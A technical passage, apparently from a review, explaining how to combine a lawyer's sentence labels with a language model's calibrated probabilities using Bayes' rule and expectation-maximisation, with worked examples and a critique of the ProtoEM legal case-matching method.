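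On new kinds of experiment, the models' scores did not come close to a common ceiling. They differed by almost nine times as much as on familiar experiments, and the largest models did best. Oh and Gobet therefore consider the noise-ceiling estimates trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. Lawyers' case files are very different from these experiments. The most similar test in Binz and colleagues' study used logic questions based on the American law school admission test. Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but it typically gave the answer a person actually chose a probability of only 19%.

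A simpler approach is to describe the lawyer to an ordinary chatbot and ask it to answer in their place. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that this would work. In data from 208,021 people, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting human choices, and this loss has grown in newer models. Adding facts about a participant, such as age, education and questionnaire answers, made almost no difference to predictions of their choices.

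Giving a model more detail about the person improves its imitation only a little. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared this "digital twin" with the real person in 19 new studies. On a measure of closeness to the person's answers, the twins scored 74.8%, models given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models.

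The twins' answers also differed less from one another than the real people's did. A panel of simulated lawyers might therefore agree on a sentence that real lawyers would disagree about, and anyone using the panel to find doubtful cases would miss it.

### Predicting when someone is right

*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) used a model imitating each participant to estimate how likely they were to be wrong, rather than how confident they felt. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, including age, occupation and working hours. A program turned each participant's first 20 judgments into if–then rules, and participants could then correct any that did not match how they decided.

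For a new case, the program finds the 10 most similar past cases with known answers, applies the person's rules to each and counts how often they give the right answer. More similar cases count for more. A past case at distance d from the new one has the weight

w = 2 / (2 + d).

A case with weight w contributes w + (1 − w)/2 if the rules get it right and (1 − w)/2 if they get it wrong, and the estimate is the average of the ten contributions. If all ten cases are at a distance of 0.5, each has a weight of 0.8. Rules that get eight of them right have an estimate of 74%, slightly closer to 50% than the unweighted 80%, because the cases are similar but not identical.

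In a test with 30 people, the rules predicted 77.5% of their judgments on 20 further cases. After people corrected the rules, this rose to 80.7%, which was not a significant improvement. People's average estimated chance of being right correlated at 0.48 with their actual accuracy, so the method can partly distinguish more accurate people from less accurate ones. This is easier than identifying which of one person's decisions are wrong.

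A better test of individual decisions used cases in which either the person or an AI model was right, but not both. Ma and colleagues' method picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%. In a larger experiment with 293 people, participants relied on the AI more appropriately when the software used these estimates, especially when the AI was wrong.

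The method works best for errors that come from a stable rule, such as Ahn's belief about remorse. It assumes that the person is consistent, so it does not model slips or changes of approach separately. One participant in an early trial said they sometimes looked at age first and sometimes at education, which a single decision tree could not represent.

### Do simulators need much data and an answer key?

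Huang and colleagues reject simulators for legal case matching on the grounds that such methods need extensive decision data with ground truth. They cite methods by Bourgin and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, but the two have quite different requirements, and neither needs both extensive decision data and ground truth.

| Method | Data from the person | Data from other people | True answers needed? |
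|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy ensemble (Cha and Lee) | 220 decisions with confidence ratings for each type of question | None | No |
| Cognitive model prior (Bourgin and colleagues) | None | Choices by many people | No |
| Correctness model (Ma and colleagues) | 20 decisions | None | Yes, for a collection of similar past cases |
| Centaur (Binz and colleagues) | Earlier choices in the same session | 10.7 million choices | No |

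The objection about ground truth applies to correctness models, although they do not need the answer to the case at hand. A lawyer's software could in principle use ELAM as its collection of past cases, if its users accepted the expert labels as true. It would be harder to turn a lawyer's marks on whole sentences into rules as simple as those about age and working hours.

The same objection does not hold for the proxy ensemble, because Cha and Lee had true labels for their X-rays but did not train the networks on them. They used the labels only to prepare the study. A physician on the team removed mislabelled images, and participants could win prizes for high confidence when they were right and low confidence when they were wrong.

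The proxy needs confidence ratings, which the lawyers in Huang and colleagues' system don't give. It also needs a fair amount of data. A lawyer would have to rate their confidence on about 27 cases as long as Zhou's to provide 220 decisions. Training the networks on the marks alone would avoid the need for ratings, but the networks would then predict only how likely the lawyer is to mark a sentence, and their uncertainty would again mix the lawyer's inconsistency with the limits of what the networks have learned.

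None of the methods that work without true answers estimates the probability of error, which a program needs to weigh a lawyer's mark against a model's.

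## Treating the true answer as hidden, with one person and one model

Kerrigan and colleagues' method, introduced earlier with the "dog" and "bear" example, can estimate how often a person is wrong without any true answers. It uses the model's probabilities instead, so its estimates depend on how good those probabilities are. One part of the method combines a person's label with the model's probabilities when the person's error rates are known. The other part estimates those rates when they are unknown, using expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the hidden answers and using those estimates to update the person's error rates.

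### Combining a mark with a probability

Suppose a lawyer marks 80% of key sentences as "key", but also 10% of the other sentences. A calibrated model gives each of 100 sentences a 0.3 probability of being key, so about 30 of them are. The lawyer marks 24 of those 30 as "key", along with 7 of the other 70. Of the 31 sentences marked "key", 24 (77%) are key.

Bayes' rule gives the same result for a single sentence. Let k be the person's label, m(q) the model's probability for answer q, and φ(k|q) the entry in the person's confusion matrix for saying k when the true answer is q. The combined probability is

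P(y = q) = φ(k|q) m(q) / [sum of φ(k|r) m(r) over all possible answers r].

For a sentence that the lawyer marks "key" and the model gives a 0.3 probability of being key, this is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77.

With two possible answers, the rule is easier to follow in odds. A "key" mark from this lawyer multiplies the model's odds of "key" by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and a "not key" mark multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. So the program should overrule a "not key" mark when the model's probability of "key" is above 82%, and a "key" mark when that probability is below 11%. These cut-offs come from the lawyer's error rates, so nobody has to guess a rule such as "follow the person unless the model is 90% sure".

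Combining the person and the model can produce fewer mistakes than either makes alone. If we add another 100 sentences, 90 of them key, and the model gives each a 0.9 probability of being key, the lawyer makes 32 mistakes over all 200 sentences. The model makes 40 if it calls a sentence key whenever it gives a probability above one half. The combined rule makes 23.

The rule assumes conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, the model's probability gives no further information about what the person will say. It also gives all of a lawyer's "key" marks the same weight, whether the lawyer was certain or close to guessing. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that the combined probability can preserve the model's calibration but generally loses the person's. A person may know that one group of cases is harder than another,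 but the confusion matrix averages over both groups.

### Estimating the error rates without answers

If the program knew the true answers, it could count. Suppose that a lawyer marked N₁ of the key sentences "key" and N₂ of them "not key", and let a be the lawyer's probability of marking a key sentence correctly. The logarithm of the probability of those marks is

N₁ log a + N₂ log(1 − a).

This is largest where N₁/a = N₂/(1 − a), which gives a = N₁/(N₁ + N₂). The best estimate is the share of key sentences that the lawyer marked "key".

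When the answers are hidden, EM replaces these counts with expected counts. It starts from a guess at the confusion matrix and repeats two steps:

1. **Expectation.** For every case, the program uses the combination rule and the current matrix to calculate P(y = q), the probability of each true answer.
2. **Maximisation.** It treats those probabilities as fractions of a case and counts again. A sentence with a 0.77 probability of being key counts as 0.77 of a key sentence and 0.23 of a sentence that is not key.

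The same calculation as before then gives the new entries:

φ(k|q) = [sum of P(y = q) over cases where the person said k] / [sum of P(y = q) over all cases].

Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as they were before, and the program stops when the matrix barely changes.

In the example, the lawyer marks "key" on 73 of the 100 sentences that the model scores at 0.9 (72 correctly and 1 by mistake) and on 31 of the 100 that it scores at 0.3. The program has only the totals, 73 and 31. Suppose its starting estimate is that the lawyer marks "key" on 70% of key sentences and 30% of the others.

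| Model's probability | Lawyer's mark | Sentences | Probability of key, starting rates | Expected key sentences | Probability of key, true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | key | 73 | 0.95 | 69.7 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | not key | 27 | 0.79 | 21.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | key | 31 | 0.50 | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | not key | 69 | 0.16 | 10.7 | 0.09 |

The expected number of key sentences is 117.3, and the lawyer marked 85.2 of these "key", so the new estimate of a is 85.2/117.3, or about 0.73. The other 82.7 sentences include 18.8 marked "key", which lowers the estimate of the second rate from 0.30 to about 0.23. A second round gives 0.75 and 0.19. By the tenth round, the estimates are 0.79 and 0.11, close to the true 0.80 and 0.10.

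Kerrigan and colleagues describe their algorithm as an extension of Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates a confusion matrix for every judge. Their algorithm estimates a confusion matrix for the person but a calibration setting for the model, and it re-estimates that setting in each round.

### Why the model can stand in for the answers

It may seem odd that the program can find the lawyer's error rates without knowing whether any single mark is right. It can do so because it knows roughly how many key sentences each group contains. Let b be the lawyer's probability of marking "key" on a sentence that isn't. The two groups give two equations:

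0.9a + 0.1b = 0.73

0.3a + 0.7b = 0.31

Multiplying the first equation by 7 and subtracting the second gives 6a = 4.8, so a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. This is the only solution, and EM is one way to find it.

One group would not be enough, because the first equation also holds if a is 0.75 and b is 0.55, or if a is 0.7 and the lawyer marks "key" on every sentence that isn't key. The model therefore has to give different probabilities to different sentences. With ELAM's four labels, there are four unknown rates for each mark, so the program needs at least four groups whose probabilities are different enough.

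Research on training models with unreliable labels uses the same equations. *Dual T* (2020) writes the probabilities of the recorded labels as an error matrix multiplied by the probabilities of the true labels, and notes that determining the matrix requires some knowledge of the truth in addition to the recorded labels. Here, the calibrated model supplies that knowledge.

The estimates are also less precise than they would be with an answer key. In real data, the lawyer's totals would vary by chance around 73 and 31. With 100 sentences in each group, the standard error would be about 0.05 for a and 0.07 for b, compared with about 0.04 and 0.03 with an answer key. The errors are much larger if the model barely separates the sentences. If it gave half of them 0.6 and the other half 0.5, the standard error of a would be about 0.32, making the estimate almost useless.

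### Starting values, swapped labels and priors

If the model's probabilities stay fixed, the starting guess usually affects only how long EM takes. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a pair of rates fits the marks, is a sum of logarithms of expressions that are linear in a and b. If the model separates the sentences, the log-likelihood therefore has a single peak, and EM converges to it from any starting rates strictly between 0 and 1.

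Starting at exactly 1 and 0 fails because those values assume that the lawyer is perfect. The expectation step then treats every mark as correct, and the maximisation step finds no mistakes. This can easily happen in practice, because programs that combine several people's labels often start from the majority vote, which is just the single label when each case has only one. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, point out that ordinary EM then estimates that every worker is perfect.

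Their solution was to train a model on all the workers' labels and judge each worker against its predictions as if they were the truth. If the model learns the general pattern, a worker who is always right will agree with it more often than one who answers at random. But they turned each prediction into a single answer, which would discard useful information in the lawyer's case. If the program treated every sentence at 0.9 as key and every sentence at 0.3 as not key, it would estimate the lawyer's rates as 0.73 and 0.31, because it would count every disagreement as the lawyer's mistake.

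Keeping the probabilities also determines which estimated answer is "yes" and which is "no". Methods that estimate everything from people's labels can fit equally well with the two answers swapped, and a lawyer who is usually right would then look the same as one who is usually wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) resolves this by assuming, for example, that a particular annotator says "yes" more often when the true answer is yes.

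A calibrated model makes this assumption unnecessary. A lawyer whose rates were 0.1 and 0.8 instead of 0.8 and 0.1 would mark "key" on about 17 of the 100 sentences at 0.9, not 73. EM could therefore detect a lawyer who had misread the form and swapped the two marks throughout. But if the model's answers were reversed, a good lawyer would appear to have swapped the marks.

When there are few marks, the program also needs a prior, an assumption about the rates made before looking at the data. Kerrigan and colleagues use one that works like adding imaginary cases to the counts. Suppose the program adds ten imaginary key sentences and ten imaginary sentences that are not key, with nine of each marked correctly. The first round then gives 0.74 and 0.21 instead of 0.73 and 0.23.

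The imaginary sentences change the estimate little when there are 200 real ones. In Zhou's case there are only eight, so the imaginary sentences would outnumber the real ones and the estimate would mostly reflect the assumption. Kerrigan and colleagues centre their prior on the model's accuracy on its own training data. This prior requires no labels from the person, but it also contains no information about them.

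### When the model is overconfident

All of this depends on the model's probabilities being right. Suppose that only 80% of the sentences it puts at 0.9 are key, and that 40% of those it puts at 0.3 are. The lawyer is the same as before, so they mark 66 sentences "key" in the first group and 38 in the second. The program, which believes the model, solves

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.66

0.3a + 0.7b = 0.38

and gets a = 0.71 and b = 0.24. The lawyer's real rates are still 0.80 and 0.10. Their true error rate is 16%, but the program puts it at 27%, because it counts the model's mistakes as the lawyer's. Nothing in the marks reveals the problem, since the wrong rates reproduce the totals of 66 and 38 exactly.

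The error then affects the combined answers. When the lawyer marks a sentence "not key" and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being key, the program labels it key with 78% confidence, although only 47% of such sentences are key. When the lawyer marks "key" and the model gives 0.3, the program puts the probability at 56%, although 84% of those sentences are key. An overconfident model therefore gets too much weight, both because its own probabilities are exaggerated and because the program underestimates the lawyer's reliability.

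An underconfident model makes the lawyer look more accurate than they are. If it assigns a probability of 0.85 where 90% of the sentences are key and 0.35 where 30% are, the equations give 0.86 and 0.02, and the lawyer's error rate appears to be 9%.

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) describes an extreme form of this problem. An anchor point is a case whose true answer is certain, so the labels people give it show how they err when that answer is true. If the case isn't certain, the estimated error matrix is the true one multiplied by another matrix, which depends on how uncertain the supposed anchor points are. In the original example, treating the sentences at 0.9 as certainly key would give an estimate of 0.73 for a instead of 0.8.

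Kerrigan and colleagues prove that, under conditional independence, the average error in the products φ(k|q) m(q) is at most the error in the confusion matrix plus the model's calibration error. When the true answers are known, more data can reduce the error in the matrix, whatever the model's quality. With EM, a miscalibrated model also distorts the matrix, and more marks from the lawyer do not help.

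### Where the calibration comes from

A common way to calibrate a model is temperature scaling, which uses a single number T. When there are two possible answers, it raises the model's odds to the power 1/T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. At T = 2, for example, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.3 becomes 0.40. Researchers normally choose T by comparing the model's probabilities with known answers, which are unavailable here.

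A small set of known answers may be enough to calibrate a model. For one of Kerrigan and colleagues' models, the average gap between stated and actual frequencies was 5.2 percentage points before calibration, 3.0 after calibration with ten labelled photographs, and still 3.0 with 5,000. The method worked less well on distorted photographs. Another model's gap fell only from 8.5 points to 7.3 with ten labels and 7.2 with about 5,000, which suggests that a single number could not describe the errors in that model's probabilities. Still, if experts have time to establish the answers to only a few sentences, calibrating the model may be a good use of those answers, because every lawyer who works with the model benefits.

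The labels could also come from older cases, but then the new cases must resemble them. Suppose 60% of the sentences were key in the cases used for calibration but only 20% are in the new ones, while key and non-key sentences each look the same as before. The model's odds are then six times too high. A sentence it gives a probability of 0.9 has a 60% chance of being key, and one it gives 0.3 has about a 7% chance. EM can also estimate such a change in proportions, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that it reaches the true proportions only if the model is already completely calibrated.

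Using the lawyer's marks as the calibration labels would be circular. The lawyer marked "key" on 73% of the sentences to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 and 31% of those to which it gave 0.3, so recalibration would change these probabilities to 0.73 and 0.31. The equations would then give a = 1 and b = 0, the values for a perfect lawyer. Hanada and Futami warn that recalibrating a model on unreliable labels can worsen its calibration to the truth, and that collecting more such labels usually doesn't remove the bias.

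Some methods calibrate language models without any labels. *BaseCal* (2026), like *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), adjusts a finished model's confidence using that of the base model it was built from. It matched temperature scaling with labels on two sets of questions and did worse on the others. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) relies on repeated answers from the model and assumes that the unlabelled questions come from the same source as those the model will face later. These methods replace the answer key with assumptions about the model, and checking those assumptions on legal files would still require some established answers.

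### Fitting the calibration and the error rates together

Kerrigan and colleagues' EM version needs no calibration labels because it estimates T along with the confusion matrix. In each round, after guessing the answers, it chooses the T that makes the model's probabilities fit those guesses best. No simple formula gives this T, so the program searches for it numerically.

The marks contain enough information only if the model's probabilities are varied enough, and two groups of probabilities are too few. In the overconfident example, T = 1 gives rates of 0.71 and 0.24, while T = 2 gives 0.86 and 0.07. Both pairs of rates are wrong even though they fit the marks perfectly.

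If the model's probabilities span a wide range, the program can in principle separate T from the lawyer's error rates. The share of sentences the lawyer marks "key" should level off near a where the model is almost certain that a sentence is key, and near b where it is almost certain that a sentence is not. The program can then estimate T from how quickly the share rises between those two levels.

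This works only if a single T describes how the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose that even when the model is almost certain a sentence is key, it is right only 80% of the time. No value of T can represent this, because temperature scaling leaves near-certainty almost unchanged. The share of sentences the lawyer marks would level off at 66% instead of 80%, and the program would estimate that the lawyer misses a third of the key sentences. Hanada and Futami show that without such a restriction on how the model is miscalibrated, one annotator's labels are generally not enough. If the annotator says "yes" unusually often, the model's probabilities may be too low, or the annotator may tend to say yes.

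A prior on T helps keep the estimate reasonable. Kerrigan and colleagues centre theirs on about 1.65 because they expect modern neural networks to be overconfident. At that value, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.79 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.37. When the marks provide little information about T, the lawyer's estimated error rates therefore depend partly on what the researchers believe about neural networks in general.

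There is some evidence that this matters in practice. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether passages from company reports met particular accounting rules, then tested 11 ways of combining the answers without labels on cases where the models disagreed. One failure they list is that the results of EM with fitted temperatures were sensitive to the limits set on those temperatures. A program trained on human labels, which also used the text, did better than all 11 methods.

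### The image experiments

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the combination rule on CIFAR-10H, the set of small photographs with many human labels described earlier. In their main example, people were wrong on 4.62% of the photographs, the model on 6.10%, and the combination on 2.85%. These results are supervised, because the researchers used the true answers both to calibrate the model and to estimate the confusion matrix.

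The next table gives supervised results for four models, averaged over 25 random divisions of the data. The people's error rate was 4.62% throughout. The "labels only" column gives the results when the program used only the model's top answer and not its probabilities.

| Model | Model alone | Combined, labels only | Combined, uncalibrated probabilities | Combined, calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
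| ResNet-110 | 11.28% | 4.70% | 4.40% | 3.83% |
| ResNet-164 | 6.10% | 4.71% | 3.05% | 2.78% |
| PreResNet-164 | 5.00% | 4.36% | 2.90% | 2.43% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.25% | 3.39% | 2.22% | 2.01% |

Most of the benefit came from keeping the model's probabilities. Without them, the combination was usually no better than the people or the model alone. Even the best model, which made fewer mistakes than the people, improved when combined with their labels. Calibration brought a further, smaller gain, but not in every case. On the most distorted photographs in a second collection, ImageNet-16H, the combined error rate with one model was 19.5% without calibration and 19.6% with it.

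Kerrigan and colleagues also varied a model's confidence without changing its answers. The combination's error rate approached the model's as the model became more overconfident, and approached the people's as the model became more underconfident.

The best-calibrated model does not always give the best predictions when combined with a person. Nalisnick and colleagues varied the temperature of one model on ImageNet-16H and found that the best-calibrated setting never gave the best combined predictions. They attribute this to double-counting, since the people and the model saw the same photographs. In a test on skin lesions, they simulated a person who saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the model saw only the picture. In that test, the best-calibrated model gave the best combined predictions. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated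 Human Experts and Classifiers*, model the dependence among experts and classifiers directly, but they treat the experts' votes as the truth.

The evidence for the EM version is thinner because Kerrigan and colleagues show its results only as curves, without a table of error rates, so the 2.85% does not apply to it. They report that it learned without any true answers at that stage to combine people's labels with the model's probabilities, and that the result outperformed both. It needed more human labels than the supervised version.

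The phrase "without any true answers" also applies only to the combining stage, because the researchers had already trained the models on correctly labelled photographs. A legal model would need similar training or another source of reliable probabilities.

For each photograph in these experiments, the researchers picked one label at random from everyone who had classified it, so the "person's" confusion matrix describes a typical annotator rather than one individual. The experiments therefore don't show how well EM would recover the habits of a particular lawyer. Singh and colleagues later extended the combination rule to teams of several people, with a separate matrix for each person. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses that version and adds a way to choose which people to ask about each case, but it sets aside some of the human-labelled data to estimate the matrices.

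## Grouping similar past decisions to judge a new one

Kerrigan and colleagues' method estimates a person's error rates from many of that person's decisions, but a lawyer starting a first case has made almost none. Huang and colleagues designed ProtoEM for this situation. It uses other lawyers' past decisions on similar sentences instead.

### How ProtoEM works

The program completes the first three steps before any lawyer uses the system.

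1. A version of the language model BERT trained on legal text turns each past sentence, along with the sentences around it, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
2. An algorithm called K-means divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves every centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats. Each cluster is a "prototype".
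3. Within each cluster, EM estimates a confusion matrix from the lawyers' marks and the matching model's probabilities, as in the last section.
4. For a new sentence, the program finds the prototype with the closest average embedding and uses its matrix.
5. The program combines the lawyer's mark with the model's probability by Bayes' rule. The matching model then compares the two cases using the sentences that come out as key.

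In Zhou's case, the finding that his conduct amounted to forgery would probably fall into a cluster with other findings of guilt, and the sentence about his remorse into one about sentencing. Suppose past lawyers marked 95% of the key sentences in the first cluster but only 65% in the second, and wrongly marked 10% of the irrelevant sentences in both. A lawyer now marks a sentence "not key", and the model gives it a 75% probability of being key. The combined probability that it is key is 14% if it belongs to the first cluster, so the program follows the lawyer, and 54% if it belongs to the second, so the program overrules the lawyer. A single matrix with an average rate of 80% would give 40% for either cluster, and the program would follow the lawyer in both cases.

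This works if errors depend on what a sentence is about, and if the current lawyer makes the same kinds of errors as earlier ones. The program uses the nearest prototype even if it is far away, so it still assigns a matrix to a sentence from an unfamiliar area of law.

### Two mistakes in the equations

The paper's formula for updating the matrix in step 3 contains an error. Let H be the lawyer's mark and y the true answer. The printed entry for true answer k and mark q is

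φ(k, q) = [sum over cases and over k of P(y = k), where H = q] / [sum over cases and over k of P(y = k)].

The correct update sums over cases only, but the printed formula also sums over the true answers. For each case, the probabilities of all the true answers add up to 1, so the formula just divides the number of sentences with mark q by the number of all sentences. The lawyer in the last section marked 104 of 200 sentences "key", so the formula would put the chance of a "key" mark at 52% whether or not a sentence was key. With such a matrix, a mark gives no information about the truth, and the combined probability always equals the model's. Huang and colleagues' combined results differ from the model's, so their program presumably used the correct sum. The formula also puts the true answer before the mark, while their combination rule puts the mark first, so anyone who programs both as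 printed must swap the rows and columns.

The other mistake is in the derivation. The method assumes conditional independence, as Kerrigan and colleagues' does. But the derivation factorises the joint probability of the mark, the true answer and the model's output M as

P(M) × P(H) × P(y | M, H),

which treats the mark and the model's output as independent even when the true answer is unknown. Two sources that both tend to be right can't be independent in this sense. The lawyer in the last section marked 73% of the sentences that the model put at 0.9 and 31% of those it put at 0.3. Full independence would require the same percentage in both groups, and EM would then have nothing to learn from.

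The factorisation that fits the assumption is P(M) × P(y | M) × P(H | y). It leads to the expression that Huang and colleagues maximise, so the mistake does not affect their method.

### Tests on simulated lawyers

Huang and colleagues tested ProtoEM on ELAM and on eCAIL, a dataset of 1,875 cases with three possible matches each and only two sentence labels. They simulated the lawyers as described earlier, by relabeling a random 10% of the key sentences as "not key". They used four clusters and 40 rounds of EM.

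The next table gives the share of case pairs that the system classified correctly using IOT-Match, the matching model Yu and colleagues introduced along with ELAM.

| How the system chose key sentences | eCAIL | ELAM |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoEM, four matrices | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| EM with one pooled matrix | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Lawyer alone | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| Key only if lawyer and model agree | 83.5% | 75.7% |
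| Model alone | 81.0% | 73.2% |
| Key if either of them marks it | 75.2% | 76.7% |

ProtoEM also beat the pooled matrix with two other matching models. The simulated lawyer's marks are the answer key with some key sentences removed, so the improvement from adding the lawyer to the model is unsurprising and less informative than the comparison between four matrices and one.

Accuracy on case pairs is an indirect measure of error rates, however, because better sentence labels did not always produce better matches. On eCAIL, the "either of them" rule keeps every sentence that the model chose and adds only key sentences, since a simulated lawyer never marks an irrelevant one. This can only improve the selection, but accuracy on case pairs fell from 81.0% to 75.2%. The matching model may perform poorly on a selection that differs from its own.

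Huang and colleagues also compared the estimated matrices with matrices counted from the true labels. They measured the distance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. The distance was 22% to 28% smaller with four clusters than with one pooled matrix, depending on the matching model. Accuracy on the sentences improved by 1.6% to 1.8%.

### Why did four matrices beat one?

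The prototypes should help when lawyers make different errors on different kinds of sentence, but the simulated lawyers did not err this way. The program randomly chose which key sentences to switch, so a lawyer marked about 90% of the key sentences correctly in every cluster and never marked an irrelevant sentence as key. The rate could differ slightly between clusters by chance, but in a cluster with 1,000 key sentences it would typically be within about one percentage point of 90%.

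Splitting the data should therefore have produced four estimates of the same matrix, each from fewer sentences. A single matrix estimated from all the data should have been at least as accurate, but it was not, so the clusters must have differed in something other than the lawyers' errors.

The most likely difference between the clusters is in the model's errors. Its probabilities may be wrong in different ways on findings of guilt and on sentencing, and EM misjudges the lawyer when they are wrong, as the last section explained. Suppose one lawyer marks 80% of key sentences and 10% of the others in both clusters below, and each row covers the same number of sentences.

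| Cluster | Model's probability of key | Sentences that are key | Lawyer marks "key" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.9 | 80% | 66% |
| Guilt | 0.7 | 60% | 52% |
| Sentencing | 0.3 | 40% | 38% |
| Sentencing | 0.1 | 20% | 24% |

The model's probabilities are 10 points too high in the first cluster and 10 points too low in the second. Treating the clusters separately, EM estimates the lawyer's two rates as 0.73 and 0.03 in the first and 0.87 and 0.17 in the second. Pooling them, it estimates about 0.70 and 0.20. By Huang and colleagues' measure, the error with separate matrices is 0.14 in each cluster, about a third lower than the 0.21 with the pooled matrix, even though the lawyer errs in exactly the same way in both clusters.

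Pooling does worse here because the clusters differ both in how the model is wrong and in how often it predicts a key sentence. If the model's probabilities had the same spread in both clusters, pooling would usually do no worse.

The example does not prove that this happened on ELAM and eCAIL. Someone could test the explanation by using the known labels to calibrate the model separately in each cluster, then running EM with one pooled matrix. If the pooled matrix then did as well as four, the clusters had been making up for the model's faults. Another useful test would be to simulate lawyers who miss 5% of the key sentences in one cluster and 35% in another, the situation ProtoEM is meant for. Repeating the simulation with different random switches would also help, since the results tables give a single figure for each setting.

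The number of clusters raises the same question. Huang and colleagues tried one, two, four, six, eight and ten. Four, six or eight worked best, and ten did worse than four, which they attribute to having fewer sentences per cluster. That is plausible because each matrix for ELAM's four labels has twelve rates to estimate, so four clusters require 48 rates and ten require 120. But if only lawyers' errors mattered in this simulation, one cluster would have worked best.

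### The simulated non-experts

Huang and colleagues simulated non-expert lawyers who miss half of the key sentences, which they describe as deciding at random. Every method of combining these lawyers' decisions with the model's was worse at identifying key sentences than the model alone, although ProtoEM came closest. They conclude that non-experts should not take part in legal case matching.

That may well be true of real non-experts, but the simulation is poor evidence for it. Someone who marked sentences at random would also mark half of the irrelevant ones. The simulated non-expert never marks an irrelevant sentence, so each of their "key" marks must be right, and the marks would be very useful to a program that accounted for this. For the 200 sentences in the last section, a calibrated model alone makes 40 mistakes. Adding a lawyer who marks half of the key sentences and nothing else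 would reduce this to 25, provided the program had the right error rates.

If the error rates are correct and the model is calibrated, adding a lawyer's marks should not lower accuracy on average, because the program can give them little weight. The poor results suggest that the estimated error rates, the model's probabilities or both were fairly inaccurate.

### Inheriting the average lawyer's errors

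ProtoEM's history contains the decisions of all practitioners, and each cluster has one matrix for everyone. ProtoEM therefore assigns a newcomer the error rates averaged over all past decisions in a cluster, so a lawyer who has marked thousands of sentences affects those rates more than one who has marked fifty.

The earlier example with two clusters also applies to two lawyers. Suppose one finds 95% of key sentences and the other finds 65%, and both wrongly mark 10% of the other sentences as key. When either lawyer marks a sentence "not key" and the model gives it a 75% probability of being key, the program uses the lawyers' average rate of 80% and accepts the lawyer's label. That is right for the first lawyer but wrong for the second.

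The experiments do not appear to test this. Each one used a single rate of switched sentences, so the lawyers in the history were apparently as accurate as the newcomer. A more realistic test would take the history from careful lawyers and then introduce a careless one, or the reverse.

### Correcting the average with a few decisions

A newcomer's own decisions can gradually replace the average. Suppose past lawyers were right 90% of the time. The program can treat this as if the newcomer had already made ten decisions and got nine right. If the newcomer then gets three out of five right, the estimate is

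(9 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.80.

The five decisions alone would give an estimate of 0.60, and the average alone would give 0.90. Statisticians call this starting assumption a beta prior. Its strength is the number of imaginary decisions it counts as, and it affects the estimate a great deal while there are few real decisions.

| Starting assumption | After 3 right out of 5 | After 30 right out of 50 |
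|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 right out of 10 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 90 right out of 100 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The right strength depends on how much lawyers differ from one another. If their true accuracies follow a beta distribution with average μ and strength S, the standard deviation between lawyers is

√(μ(1 − μ) / (S + 1)).

With an average of 90%, a strength of 10 implies a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and a strength of 100 implies 3. A history that recorded who made each decision would help estimate this variation, but ProtoEM's pooled matrices don't distinguish between individual lawyers.

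Counting three right out of five also requires an answer key. Without one, the program must use EM's expected counts, which depend on the model. Suppose the average lawyer marks 80% of key sentences and 10% of the others, and the program gives each rate the weight of ten observed sentences. A newcomer then marks five sentences "not key", though the model gives each a 0.9 probability of being key. If an expert confirmed that all five were key, the newcomer's estimated rate of finding key sentences would fall from 0.80 to 8/15, or 0.53. EM without an answer key lowers it to 0.57. This drop is almost as large, but it depends entirely on the model being right about those five sentences.

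Huang and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, in which the program would update ProtoEM after each conversation with a lawyer.

### Asking newcomers how good they are

Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, use a beta prior for each type of case. Their method is for learning to defer, in which a program either answers a case itself or passes it to a human expert. A new expert can state how accurate they think they are on a type of case, p, and how confident they are in that figure, c. The prior then counts as

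1 + c × p × (s − 2) right answers and 1 + c × (1 − p) × (s − 2) wrong ones,

where s sets the maximum strength. They recommend 10. An expert who claims 90% accuracy with full confidence starts with 8.2 right and 1.8 wrong, so the estimate is 0.82. After three right answers out of five, it falls to 0.75. With half the confidence, the same expert would start at 0.77 and fall to 0.69.

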